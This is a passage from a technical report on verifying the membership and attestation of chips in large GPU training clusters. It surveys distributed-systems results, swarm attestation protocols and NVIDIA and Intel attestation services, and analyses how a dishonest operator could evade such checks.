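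- **Completeness:** from some time on, at least one healthy member permanently suspects every member that has crashed.
- **Accuracy:** from some time on, there is at least one healthy member that no healthy member suspects.

The failure detector's guarantees only have to hold long enough for the group to reach a decision. Timeouts usually achieve this if they lengthen after each mistake. If the limit is 60 seconds and a chip's message arrives after 75, the detector stops treating the chip as failed and raises the limit to, say, 90. If the detector keeps making mistakes, the group may fail to decide, but it will never make two conflicting decisions.

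Chandra and Toueg assume that delays are accidental. If a verifier lengthens its timeouts after late replies, an operator could delay replies on purpose until the timeouts are long enough to hide real work, so the verifier should also set a maximum. It should record a late chip as suspected, not failed, and correct the entry if later evidence contradicts it.

### Whether a group can agree on its own members

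Chandra and Toueg describe how Isis, an early system for building fault-tolerant groups, forced wrongly suspected members to crash so that its failure detector never appeared to be wrong. A member then had to rejoin as if it had just started. A verifier could similarly keep its list of chips unambiguous by removing any chip that is silent at the deadline, even if it was only slow, and requiring fresh attestation before it returns.

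This approach still cannot guarantee agreement. *On the Impossibility of Group Membership* (Chandra, Hadzilacos and colleagues, 1996) proves that members of an asynchronous system cannot reliably maintain a single agreed membership list if some may crash, even if the protocol is allowed to remove or kill healthy members.

Part of the later debate was about how to define the problem. Anceaume, Charron-Bost and colleagues, in *On the Formal Specification of Group Membership Services*, examined the two most cited definitions and found that one allowed undesirable behaviour and that useless protocols could satisfy the other. Franceschetti and Bruck (2000), in *On the Possibility of Group Membership Protocols*, identified the main assumptions behind the 1996 proof and gave an algorithm for a weaker version of the problem. Their related paper, *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem*,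 requires members to keep a consistent history of membership lists so that they can put failures and recoveries in order, and a verifier needs much the same history.

*From Set Membership to Group Membership* (Schiper and Toueg, 2003) gives a simpler explanation of the 1996 result, which Toueg co-authored. It separates the question of which members are alive from the task of agreeing on successive lists. The proof begins with two members on the same list. If either dies, the other must eventually be able to remove it. Now suppose both are alive, each asks to remove the other, and the network delays all messages between them. Each receives the same messages as it would if the other were dead, so each adopts a list containing only itself. The difficulty comes from the need to agree, so it would also arise if the list contained something other than members, such as unsold airline seats.

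So in practice, the machines that keep a list can be separate from the machines on it. Verifiers could maintain a list of chips without the chips ever voting.

Schiper and Toueg also set out optional rules about who may change a list and when. Under one rule, a request applies only to the version of the list it was made for. Suppose an operator asks to replace chip A with chip B on list 417, but another repair has already produced list 418. The request lapses, and the operator must resubmit it. This causes some extra work in a cluster whose list changes 160 times a day, but it prevents an old approval from taking effect after circumstances have changed.

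### Replacing members one list at a time

Systems for changing groups usually number their membership lists and call each one a view, which corresponds to a membership epoch. *Group Communication Specifications* (Conan, 2024) defines the central rule of virtual synchrony, the model that Isis introduced: if two members take part in the same two consecutive views, they receive the same messages in the earlier one. In training, this rule would make all surviving replicas agree on which gradient exchanges belonged to an epoch before the next one began.

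The old group usually has to authorise the new one. In Isis, a majority of the group that kept the list had to acknowledge each change to its own membership. If some members have not yet received a change, the old and new groups can make conflicting decisions. Suppose a repair replaces two of 12 members at once. Seven members of the old list and seven of the new one could then be 14 different machines. If the repair replaces only one member, just 13 machines are involved, so two sets of seven must share at least one. Larger changes need either several steps or approval from quorums of both lists, which the Microsoft ledger software described earlier requires.

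After 12 such single replacements, none of the original members remains, although a proper quorum approved every step. A chain of approvals therefore shows that each list legitimately follows the previous one, but provides no evidence about the removed hardware.

Members that leave also keep their keys, so seven of the original 12 could later sign a false successor to the first list. Trusted counters would prevent this, because they have already passed the number that successor would need. But an operator can take retired chips apart at leisure, and anyone who extracts their keys can bypass the counters. A verifier that recorded the genuine successor at the time would reject the forgery, but one that joined later would have to choose between two properly signed histories.

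### Limits on how fast a group may change

The cryptocurrency network Ethereum faces the same problem and handles it partly by limiting churn. Its validators are computers that vote on the order of transactions. Their owners deposit ether as security, and the network can confiscate part of the deposit if a validator signs two conflicting blocks. A validator that could leave at once might withdraw its deposit and then release a conflicting block without risking the money. According to *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue*, a guide for operators, validators have to queue to leave so that they remain punishable for long enough.

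The limits have changed several times. *EIP-7514* (dapplion and Beiko, 2023) proposed a cap of eight new validators per 6.4-minute period, which Ethereum also calls an epoch, but the cap did not apply to exits. A later change applied the same cap to exits, now expressed as 256 ETH per period, or 57,600 ETH a day. About 34 million ETH is deposited, so a third of it would take more than six months to exit. *Glamsterdam*, the staking company Figment's preview of a network upgrade, reports that the exit queue grew sharply in late 2025 and calls the limit arguably stricter than security requires.

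Robust Incentives Group's *EIP-8061* proposes to quadruple the limit on exits and make it proportional to the total deposit again. The drawback is that the weak subjectivity period would fall by about half, to seven days. This period is roughly how long a computer can stay offline and still identify the genuine history when it reconnects.

A training cluster has a similar period. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs had 80 failures a day, and each led to the replacement of eight original chips, half of the original chips would remain after 78 days. A verifier that lost contact for less than 11 weeks would therefore find a majority of the chips it knew. The actual period should be longer, because most failures don't lead to hardware being removed.

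A strict limit on exits would not work for failures, because a dead GPU cannot wait in a queue. The more flexible proposals are a better model. *Adding flexibility to Ethereum's exit queue* would allow 50,400 exits in any two weeks, which is the same average as 16 per period but leaves room for a burst. *Dynamic Exit Churn Limit Using Historical Unused Capacity* would carry unused exits forward. Even these rules would reject an honest operator after a power cut that stopped the whole cluster. A verifier could instead let a removed chip stop working immediately but delay taking it off the list of chips that the operator has to account for.

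### One owner controls every chip

The group-size bounds assume a maximum number of liars, so a designer needs a reason to believe that the number will stay within that limit. Castro and Liskov assume that members fail independently. To make this plausible under attack, they recommend that each member run different software and have a different administrator. A training cluster meets neither condition, because its thousands of identical chips run the same firmware and have one administrator.

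An operator that can install altered software on one GPU can usually install it on all of them, so in a cluster of 98,304 GPUs, the realistic number that report falsely is either close to zero or close to 98,304. If all of them voted, the 3f + 1 bound would tolerate at most 32,767 such faulty GPUs. Chun and colleagues make the same distinction more generally. In their "faulty application" model, an honest owner defends its machines against malware, and a vote among those machines can help. In their "faulty operator" model, the owner is the attacker, and only a component that a third party controls can be trusted. For GPU attestation, that third party is the chip's manufacturer.

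Even if the manufacturer's protections hold and no chip can lie, the operator still controls the cables. It could disconnect five of the 12 replicas, and the other seven would form a valid quorum and truthfully confirm that the five had stopped responding. Their vote would not protect the verifier, because the five disconnected replicas contain 40,960 GPUs, which could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a week at the rate assumed earlier. Castro and Liskov warn of a related attack on protocols that depend on timing, in which an attacker delays honest members until the group expels them. They note that this is generally easier than taking control of an honest member.

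Voting among chips has one plausible use against a dishonest operator. An attacker who extracts keys physically has to do so chip by chip, so requiring thousands of signatures would multiply the work. This advantage disappears if a flaw in the shared firmware exposes all the keys at once. Voting also tolerates only a limited number of faulty members, and *Tiered Fault Tolerance for Long-Term Integrity* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2009) argues that services that run for long enough inevitably exceed such limits. The paper is about archives, which have to last much longer than a training run, but a treaty might have to cover the same chips for years.

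### What still works when the operator is dishonest

An ordered list is useful even if some chips are dishonest, as long as the verifier holds a commitment to it, as with the hash chain described earlier. *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* (Maniatis and Baker, 2003) proposes a more elaborate version for systems whose parts do not trust one another. A skip list has extra links that jump over many entries, so a verifier could connect two distant epochs in a few dozen steps instead of checking all 14,400 changes in a 90-day run.

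Contradictory statements are even more useful, because they do not require a majority. If an operator signs two different lists with the number 418, anyone who holds both can prove that it lied. But as Chun and colleagues point out in their work on trusted logs, recipients who see different histories cannot discover this unless they compare them. Levin and colleagues describe PeerReview, a system in which witnesses collect tamper-evident records of all messages and check them. It detects lies eventually instead of preventing them, and its traffic grows with the square of the number of witnesses, which is manageable for a handful of verifiers.

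Both the operator and the chips have to sign each list because a training job can split. If six replicas sign one version of list 418 and the other six sign another, no chip has contradicted itself, but an operator that signed both versions would have. Requiring approval from seven of the 12 replicas on list 417 would also ensure that the verifier accepted at most one version, provided that no chip could sign both. A half of the job without approval could still continue running.

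The agreement protocols themselves are most useful among the verifiers, where independence is realistic. Rival governments and an international body would have different staff, different software and little reason to lie for one another. Four of them could use Castro and Liskov's protocol to agree on each new list, even if one was dishonest:

1. One verifier, the primary, gives the proposed list the number 418 and sends it to the other three.
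2. Each of the three sends the list's hash to all the others, unless it has already accepted a different list 418.
3. A verifier that has matching messages from three of the four, including the primary's proposal, announces that it is ready to commit.
4. It accepts the list once three verifiers, including itself, have made this announcement.

If the primary sends different lists to different verifiers, at most one list can receive three matching messages. If it sends nothing, the other verifiers replace it after a timeout. A court or regulator outside the group needs only two matching confirmations, because at least one of them comes from an honest verifier.

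Four verifiers are too few if two of them might collude, for example because their governments are allied. Tolerating two dishonest verifiers takes seven in total, or five with trusted counters. With seven, the quorum is five, so any three governments could block every new list by refusing to answer. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether repaired chips may work while the verifiers are deadlocked.

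## Tested protocols for attesting large groups of devices

When a single operator runs a cluster, having the chips attest one another gives an outsider little assurance. Mutual attestation is more useful in networks of cheap embedded devices, such as factory sensors or drones, whose owner wants to find malware. Researchers call such a network a swarm, and since 2015 they have designed dozens of protocols for attesting one as a unit. Most of these protocols count a device that does not respond as compromised, which causes problems in a cluster where chips are routinely taken offline for repair.

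### How SEDA counts a swarm

Asokan, Brasser and colleagues published the first of these protocols, *SEDA*, in 2015. Before deployment, the owner gives each device a signing key and a certificate that states the hash of its approved software. Neighbouring devices exchange certificates and agree on a secret key for each link. An attestation then runs as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce to one device, the initiator, which creates a session number and passes it to its neighbours.
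2. Each device takes the first neighbour that sends it this number as its parent, and passes the number on. It turns down later requests from other neighbours, so that nobody counts it twice. The links form a spanning tree, which reaches every device exactly once.
3. Each device collects reports from its children and compares each child's measurement with the hash in the child's certificate.
4. It adds up how many devices below it reported and how many passed. It sends both totals to its parent with a measurement of its own software, authenticated with the key for that link.
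5. The initiator signs the final totals and its own measurement. The verifier knows the size of the swarm and accepts the result only if every device reported and passed.

Devices on the same level of the tree work in parallel, so the time needed grows with the depth of the tree. A binary tree of a million devices has only 20 levels.

The two totals contain some information about absent devices. Suppose a swarm has eight devices, seven of them below the initiator. If one at the edge of the tree has altered software, the initiator reports that six of seven passed. If the same device does not respond, the initiator reports that six of six passed. SEDA's verifier rejects both results. Asokan and colleagues argue that the verifier can ignore the difference, because the device is not working correctly in either case. That is reasonable for an owner who will fix the device, but a verifier who suspects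 the owner needs to know whether the device had altered software or did not respond.

SEDA also depends on every parent to count correctly. An attacker who extracts the keys of one device can forge the results for that device and the whole branch below it.

### Untrusted collectors and the level of detail

*SANA* (2016) removes the need to trust the devices that collect the reports. Each device signs its own result, and any machine can merge the signatures into one that anybody can check. In a GPU cluster, the operator's management software could then collect the reports, since it could withhold a signature but not forge one. Several governments could also check the same result independently. *PADS* (Ambrosin, Conti and colleagues, 2018) lists two drawbacks of SANA, which are that it puts a heavy load on cheap devices and that all devices must stay connected during the attestation. The load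 would hardly matter for a GPU server.

Merging reports can also discard detail. *LIghtweight Swarm Attestation*, by Carpent, ElDefrawy and colleagues, introduced a scale for how much information a group report gives the verifier. The table applies this scale to the earlier example, in which eight of 1,000 chips stop responding.

| Level of detail | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|
| Binary | At least one chip did not pass |
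| Count | 992 chips passed |
| List | Which 992 passed, and therefore which eight did not |
| List with a separate entry for silence | Which eight were silent, and that no chip failed its check |
| List with topology | The same, and how the chips that answered were connected |

The fourth row matters most for absences, although it is not a separate level on their scale. The two versions of their protocol, LISA, differ on this point. In LISAα, devices forward one another's reports unchanged, and the verifier sorts all devices into those that passed, failed or did not reply. In LISAs, each device waits for its children's reports, checks them and sends a combined list. A device there that finds its own software altered sends no report, so the verifier cannot tell whether a silent device failed its check or did not reply for another reason.

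Another problem with combining reports is that if a device in LISAs loses contact with its parent just as it should report, the verifier loses the results of every device below that device. One broken server could make hundreds of healthy chips look absent. In LISAα, some of those reports might still arrive.

Knowing the topology would help explain why chips fail to respond, because eight unresponsive chips in one server suggest a shared fault. Carpent and colleagues describe how LISAs could report topology, but Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, who compare 40 protocols in *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), know of none that implements topology reporting.

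These reductions in traffic matter much less in a data centre than in a radio network. As calculated earlier, hourly checks of 100,000 chips produce about 28 reports per second. A verifier could collect these individually, so there is little reason to accept only a total.

### Devices that move or go silent

A spanning tree breaks when devices move, so PADS does not use one. At a preset time, each device measures its own software and records the result. It then broadcasts its record of the whole swarm, which its neighbours merge with their own. After enough rounds, all connected devices hold the same list, so the verifier can request it from any of them. Each device's status takes two bits, so a list for 100,000 chips would take up 25 kilobytes.

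Ambrosin and colleagues also argue that a device's silence does not prove it is compromised. A healthy device may be busy, asleep or out of range, while a compromised one may deliberately not respond. PADS therefore classifies each device as healthy, compromised or unknown. The eight silent chips should also be recorded as unknown, although this only postpones the decision about what to do with them. The version of PADS that Ambrosin and colleagues evaluated would be unsuitable for a cluster because all devices share one secret key. An operator that extracted the key from a single chip could forge the entire list.

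SALAD, another protocol for moving devices, gives each device its own key to limit this damage. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, it attests only a sample of the devices.

Ahmadi and colleagues also distinguish two standards of correctness. Under the weak standard, a device reported as healthy must have been healthy at some point during the attestation, but a report of "unhealthy" may be wrong. The strong standard requires both verdicts to be right. They classify 16 of the 40 protocols, including SEDA, SALAD and SCAPI, as aiming only for the weak standard. They explain that users of these protocols care more about not trusting a bad device than about avoiding false alarms.

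*Remote Attestation*, a literature review by Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020), points out that treating a device that stops answering as compromised is not always sufficient. In a hospital or a nuclear reactor, for instance, the owner cannot just disregard the device. A verifier of a GPU cluster has a similar problem, because under this rule it would have to disregard thousands of honest chips a month.

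### Absence as a sign of attack

Some protocols are designed to detect when a device is absent from the network. The best known is DARPA (unrelated to the US defence agency), which Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues published in 2016. It addresses an attacker who steals a device and extracts its keys. The attacker has to open the chip's packaging and probe the circuits, which usually takes several hours to weeks, and the device must be off the network for at least part of that time. DARPA therefore treats a long enough absence as a possible sign of attack.

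Every device regularly broadcasts a heartbeat with its identity and the time, authenticated with its key. The other devices forward the heartbeats and record which ones arrived. The verifier collects these records at the next attestation. An attacker who has extracted the keys by then cannot fill a gap in a device's heartbeats, because the other devices have already recorded it.

The interval between heartbeats has to be short enough to expose the fastest possible attack:

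T_attack > T_heartbeat + 2δ + T_message

Here δ is the largest difference between two devices' clocks, and T_message is the longest time a message takes to cross the network. With heartbeats every five minutes, clocks within one second of each other, and messages that take up to two seconds, a device could be away for at most 5 minutes and 4 seconds without leaving a gap. If an attack takes hours, the verifier could use a much longer interval.

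If no heartbeat is missing, the protocol guarantees that nobody took a device away for long enough to attack it. A fault, a lost message or a split in the network can also cause a missing heartbeat, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept such false alarms to avoid missing attacks.

DARPA has no procedure for clearing a device that returns after an absence. In the version that keeps full records, the verifier learns which device was absent and when, and has to decide whether to clear it. A more compact version keeps a single flag on each device, which changes as soon as any other device misses a heartbeat, so the verifier learns only that some device was absent. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) objects that one lost message can make the whole network count as compromised.

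In their own protocol, which later work calls SCAPI, the heartbeat serves as a key. In each period, a leader device issues a new secret, which the others pass from neighbour to neighbour. To receive it, a device must prove that it has the previous one. A device that is away for a whole period misses a secret and can't obtain any later ones, which excludes it from the group. If the leader fails, the remaining devices elect another.

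SCAPI also needs far fewer messages. In DARPA, every device must receive a heartbeat from every other device, so traffic grows with the square of the number of devices. With 100,000 devices, DARPA requires 10 billion deliveries per period, while SCAPI requires roughly 100,000. The difference is decisive for battery-powered radios but matters less in a cluster. At 100 bytes per heartbeat, each GPU running DARPA would receive 10 MB per period, which takes 8 milliseconds on a 10-gigabit link.

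Under SCAPI, a locked-out device can rejoin only if someone enrols it again. The owner can add a device at any time by giving it the current secret. This suits an owner defending its own network, but in a cluster the owner is the party under suspicion, so the verifier would have to control enrolment.

Ahmadi and colleagues list eight protocols that detect absence through heartbeats, regularly changing secrets or frequent attestation. Three of them show different ways to respond:

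- **US-AID** uses DARPA's heartbeats but has no central verifier. Neighbours check one another, keep lists of healthy and unhealthy devices, and can cut off the unhealthy ones.
- **EAPA** lets healthy devices report an absence to the verifier, which then deletes the missing device from its map of the network.
- **HolA** attests frequently and starts the heartbeats only when a device misses an attestation. It treats the device as suspect only if the silence lasts as long as an attack would.

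HolA's approach is the most useful for a cluster because a brief network fault would lead to further checks before any accusation. BFB is the only protocol in the comparison that lets a group pass with a limited number of devices in an invalid state, which is similar to an absence allowance.

### The heartbeat rule in a GPU cluster

A hypothetical verifier applies a ten-minute heartbeat rule to the 2,048 servers (16,384 GPUs) that trained Llama 3. Meta attributed 220 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPU processors or GPU memory. It did not publish how many servers it removed, so we assume one for each of these faults.

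That would be about four servers a day. If repairs ended with a stress test like Reflection AI's, each server would be away for at least two hours, and all 220 would become suspects. With DARPA's compact version and one attestation a day, the verifier would learn on 98% of days that at least one server had been absent. With SCAPI and without new enrolments, the cluster would lose up to 220 servers, 11% of its total, in 54 days. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate would have 25 new suspect servers a day.

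A longer threshold would help only with the quickest repairs, because some faults can take days to find. Replacement chips are a bigger problem, because a spare that has spent three months in a warehouse has been offline longer than almost any attack would take.

The rule therefore needs a way to clear returning and new hardware. Attestation alone cannot do this, because someone may have extracted the chip's keys, and stolen keys would produce a valid report. The verifier would need evidence of where the chip had been (a later section covers proposals for this).

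Two of DARPA's assumptions also fit a cluster badly. Ibrahim and colleagues leave out attacks that read a key from a running device's power use or electromagnetic emissions, because the device never has to go offline. They expect the bulky equipment for such an attack to attract attention, but it might not in the operator's own data centre. They also assume that the attacker cannot capture every device, since at least one honest device has to record when others are offline, but an operator has physical access to every device.

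Most importantly, the threshold is based on how long it takes to steal keys. Undeclared computing has no such minimum time, so an operator could do it between heartbeats, as with any fixed schedule of checks. Heartbeats can help protect the chips' keys, but the verifier needs another way to account for gaps shorter than the threshold.

### What researchers tested

Most of the published results come from simulations based on the speed of very small processors.

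| Protocol | Basis for the timings | Network | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEDA | Two prototype designs, at 8 and 24 MHz | Up to 1,000,000 simulated devices | In tree networks, time grows with the logarithm of the number of devices | Asokan and colleagues |
| DARPA | A security design for cheap devices | 1,000 simulated devices | 13 seconds for one round of heartbeats | Ibrahim and colleagues |
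| LISA | Raspberry Pi 2 | Up to 40 emulated devices | LISAs takes two to eight times as long as LISAα | Carpent and colleagues |

SEDA's run-time formula gives about 67 seconds, plus transmission time, for a million of the 8 MHz devices in a binary tree. The initiator's single digital signature takes 57 of those seconds, a figure Asokan and colleagues estimated rather than measured. A 2016 poster, *Toward a secure and scalable attestation*, reports a simulated run time of 5.3 seconds for 50,000 devices.

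LISA's test was much smaller but more realistic in that each emulated device used Linux's real network software. At 40 devices, LISAα sent about three times as much data per device as LISAs because it forwards every report separately. All three tests used programmed delays in place of the cryptographic calculations.

These results are good evidence that attesting a large group need not take long. A server has far more computing power than any of these devices, so speed should not be the obstacle in a cluster. The designers avoided standard security chips because of their cost and complexity. *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) also lists the need for powerful hardware as a disadvantage of TPMs, but GPU servers meet that need.

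The evidence that these protocols are secure is weaker. Ahmadi and colleagues found that most designers support their security claims with proof sketches or informal arguments. Ahmadi's team used an automated prover to check one protocol, SIMPLE+, in a model with two devices and up to two rounds of attestation. SIMPLE+ met the weaker of two correctness standards but failed the stronger one, partly because it counts unresponsive devices as unhealthy.

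None of these tests covers an owner who wants to cheat. In SEDA, the owner installs the keys and certifies the approved software, and Asokan and colleagues explicitly assume that the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could certify altered software, and every parent device in the tree would then approve it. For its own GPUs, NVIDIA already installs the keys and certifies the approved software.

The tests also don't resemble a cluster under constant repair. SEDA and LISA require the network to stay connected and essentially unchanged during an attestation, and DARPA requires a permanent connection between all devices. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer tested SCAPI in networks whose connections change. But a device that moves out of radio range is still the same device when it returns, while repairs may replace a server's GPUs.

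Most of the 40 protocols check only program memory, where a device stores its instructions. A few also check its data or the order in which instructions run. A correct result means that the device has the approved software, but it doesn't show which training run the device is part of. A GPU could pass every check and never miss a heartbeat while training an undeclared model.

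## Attestation services in use, and whether a failed check stops the work

Researchers have run the group protocols of the previous section mostly in simulations, but NVIDIA and Intel operate services that attest real GPUs in small groups. Both companies explain in detail how a check succeeds, but much less about what happens when a device fails its check, stops replying or replaces another. Whoever administers the GPUs usually also decides whether a failed check has any consequences.

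### Three services behind each check

NVIDIA runs three online services for attestation. One publishes reference measurements, the approved hashes for each version of the driver and firmware. A second reports whether a certificate is still valid. The third, the Remote Attestation Service, compares a GPU's evidence with the reference measurements and returns a signed result. Customers can do this comparison on their own computers, but they still need data from the other two services.

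NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service has accepted evidence from several GPUs in one request since August 2024, according to the company's *Releases*. Intel's Trust Authority, which combines evidence from a server's processor and its GPUs, accepts at most eight GPUs per request. Checking the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 through Trust Authority would take at least 2,048 requests.

The result contains one overall pass or fail and an entry for each GPU. A label such as GPU-3 gives only the GPU's position in the request, so after a repair it may refer to a different chip. Each entry in Intel's sample result also contains a device identifier, which a verifier could check against its member list. Without that check, an operator could submit evidence from only seven of a server's eight GPUs, all seven could pass, and nothing in the documented format would show that the eighth was missing.

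### Eight GPUs and four switches

NVIDIA's Hopper generation has a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to one confidential virtual machine. This is an isolated environment whose memory the host's administrator cannot read. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes how a verification tool checks the group:

1. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each has the right settings for confidential computing.
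2. It collects evidence from the GPUs and checks it, either locally or through the remote service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it checks the switches in the same way.
4. If the switches pass, it checks that all the devices are connected in the expected layout.
5. It sets the GPUs to "ready" and displays the results.

If a GPU fails its check, the tool does not go on to check the switches. NVIDIA does not specify a time limit for a device that doesn't reply or a procedure for a replaced one. According to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2025), it supports only a layout of eight GPUs and four switches, so a server with seven working GPUs presumably can't use this mode until someone repairs it. The notes also describe an older firmware version with which a GPU or switch could disappear from the server's internal connections during a power cycle and return only after a reboot.

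An outside verifier could run part of this check. According to NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide*, the tool accepts evidence files collected earlier, together with their nonce. The verifier would have to choose the nonce, because the tool otherwise generates one on the operator's machine.

Whether a failed check stops the work depends on the ready setting. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025) that programs can run on the GPU only after successful attestation. But according to the release notes, users can enable the setting manually, and in NVIDIA's newer software a successful check does not enable it. NVIDIA says the user or the management software must do so, which takes a single command. GPUs started in a developer mode are ready from the beginning, although they would fail attestation.

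This arrangement suits a company that rents GPUs and wants to protect its own data, because it has no reason to skip the check. An operator with something to hide could enable the setting without running the check. NVIDIA also describes no mechanism that withdraws the setting when a later check fails. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service, such as a host cutting the network or the power, from the threats the design addresses, but a verifier of a cluster has to worry about it.

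Protected mode has drawbacks for large training runs too. In the August 2025 release, it was incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which large jobs normally depend on to exchange data directly between network cards and GPU memory. On Hopper, changing the encryption keys requires restarting the virtual machine. The mode also covers only one server, so the Llama 3 cluster would have been 2,048 separate groups, with no attestation that they belonged together.

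### Racks of 72 GPUs

In NVIDIA's newer systems, the natural group to attest is a rack of 72 GPUs with its processors and switches. According to NVIDIA, separate security circuits in a GB200 rack's switch tray sign measurements for the management controller, the main processor's firmware, a programmable chip and the two switch chips. The management controller can collect these measurements for the verifier. A TPM measures the software that starts the switch's operating system, but the verifier must request those results through a different interface. NVIDIA specifies the format of every request and reply, but not what should happen if one component fails.

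Ordinary repairs can also leave errors in a rack's own records. In release notes for the GB300 rack, NVIDIA (2026) reports that after someone replaced a tray, records of the old GPUs remained and the new ones did not appear properly. The notes list this as fixed, but their known issues still include replaced GPUs that appear at location 0.0.0.0. NVIDIA recommends a query that returns only the current GPUs. A verifier would also want the old entries, because comparing them with the current ones shows which chips were removed (a later section covers how to identify replacements).

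Another bug could make GPUs hang after about 67 days without a restart. If an operator had started 100 racks on the same day, 7,200 GPUs could have stopped responding at about the same time, in the middle of a three-month run. NVIDIA has fixed the bug, but it shows that non-malicious failures can coincide when GPUs are started on the same day.

The latest rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera processors. NVIDIA says that its confidential computing covers the full rack, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it encrypts data travelling between the GPUs and processors. In a June 2026 talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, discussed how to attest such a rack as a single trusted system. They identified two open problems that matter here:

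- Standards for attestation policies have gaps. How to treat a rack with 71 good GPUs and one bad one is a question for such a policy.
- Separate components need a secure link that binds them into one system. Without it, a device could relay the verifier's challenge to a genuine device elsewhere and return the reply as its own.

Even if NVIDIA solves both problems, a verifier would still have to combine a separate result for each rack in a training cluster. One planned Vera Rubin site will have 27,500 GPUs, or about 382 racks.

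### Monitoring a whole fleet

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service comes closest to covering a whole cluster. It is free and optional, and works through a small program that the operator installs on each server. NVIDIA checks each enrolled GPU once a day or on demand and displays a pass or fail on a dashboard. Attestation is available for Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but Hopper GPUs get only health monitoring.

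The service records failures but does not act on them. Its program cannot change a server's settings, and NVIDIA says the service contains no kill switch, according to Converge Digest. Operators can mute a type of alert for the entire fleet and choose how long to keep the data (365 days by default), according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

These features suit a maintenance tool. A verifier could use the same service if the operator gave up the right to mute alerts or delete data. The verifier would also need an independent list of the chips that should be enrolled, and would have to add random checks between the daily ones.

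### Failed checks without a violation

A failed check can have many innocent causes. The remedies in the table come partly from NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

| Cause | Chips likely to fail together | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chip or broken cable | One GPU or one server | Repair or replacement |
| Wrong settings | One GPU, or all those with the same settings | Reset, reload the driver and check again |
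| No reference value for a new version | Every GPU with that version | Use a supported version |
| Expired certificate for a reference value | Every GPU with that version | Update the driver or firmware |
| Outage of an attestation service | Every GPU that depends on it | Retry later |
| Missing access key | Every GPU in the operator's requests | Obtain a key |
| Bug in the checking software | Every device of one type | Correct the software |

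Most of these causes affect many chips at once. In Intel's sample result, the certificate for the firmware's reference values expires on 17 October 2027. If an operator forgot to update, every GPU with that firmware would fail the check on the same day, even though the chips had not changed. In the forum post *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer pointed to a report that NVIDIA had no reference file for one version of the H200's firmware. Red Hat recorded a bug that made checks on a newer AMD processor fail every time.

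Changes at the verifier's end can have the same effect. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's service passed certain pre-release drivers even though their certificates were on hold. After that, customers had to request an exception, so a driver that had passed could start to fail on the same chip. On 5 August 2025, NVIDIA changed how software must present its access key, which broke compatibility with older versions. According to an NVIDIA notice, the company planned to start limiting requests without a key on 15 August.

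A verifier can confirm a shared cause fairly easily, because other customers with the same firmware will have the same problem. But a mass failure makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide diverted GPUs. If 10,000 GPUs fail attestation because of an expired certificate, the verifier learns nothing from the failure of 50 more that the operator has diverted.

### A documented outage

On 10 June 2025, NVIDIA's status page reported problems with the cloud platform that hosts its attestation services. The incident lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes from the first notice to the final one. The page lists the three attestation services separately but does not record whether the incident affected them.

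If it did, a verifier that checked every GPU hourly would have missed two or three checks on each chip, and a rule that halted work after one missed check would have stopped every cluster that depended on the service.

A rule that required attestation only at startup would have been less disruptive, since running jobs could have continued. But large jobs restart often. At the Llama 3 run's rate of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, a job would have had a 58% chance of at least one interruption during the outage, and an interrupted job could not have resumed until the service returned. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* describes a product that can create this kind of dependence by requiring a successful check by NVIDIA's service before a program gets access to the GPU.

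Local copies of the data reduce the risk. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a version that runs at the customer's own site and stores reference and revocation data there. It suits sites without an internet connection, which a secretive operator or a government may prefer. But a copy the operator controls could be out of date, so an outside verifier should check the dates of the signed data or keep its own copy.

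### Why silence cannot count as a pass

A policy is fail-open if work continues when a check fails or returns no result, and fail-closed if the work stops. Web browsers show the danger of failing open silently.

A browser connecting to a website can ask the issuer of the site's certificate whether the certificate is still valid. Browsers that made this check usually accepted the certificate if no answer arrived, because insisting on an answer would have blocked many honest sites. But an attacker who has stolen a website's key and controls the victim's connection can also block the answer, so the check fails to prevent the attack it was meant to stop.

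The operator of a GPU cluster is in an even better position than this attacker, because it controls all the cluster's connections. If the verifier treats a missing report as a pass, an operator with altered firmware can withhold the real report instead of forging one.

A verifier can tolerate short outages without making this mistake. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the revocation service signs each answer ("good", "revoked" or "unknown") and sets how long it is valid. The verifier could accept a stored "good" until it expires, then treat the chip as unverified if the service is still down. If answers were valid for 24 hours, a certificate NVIDIA had just revoked would pass for at most another day.

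### Ways to make a failed check matter

Withholding keys is the method closest to current practice. In NVIDIA's design for confidential containers (isolated packages of software), a program must attest before it receives any secret. NVIDIA explains elsewhere that a key broker releases the key that decrypts a model only after this check. This protects a model's owner against an untrustworthy data centre, but it gives a verifier little power over a company that trains its own model, because the company already has the data and the weights. The program also doesn't need the key once the model is in memory, so failing a later check would not stop the run.

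Expiring licences would give the verifier more control. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep working. The regulator could withhold the next licence until auditors had received evidence that the chip followed the rules. With offline licensing, the operator can deliver a signed licence as a file, so the chip needs no permanent connection. The chip would need a reliable clock or counter to detect when the licence had expired, and firmware that the operator could not replace.

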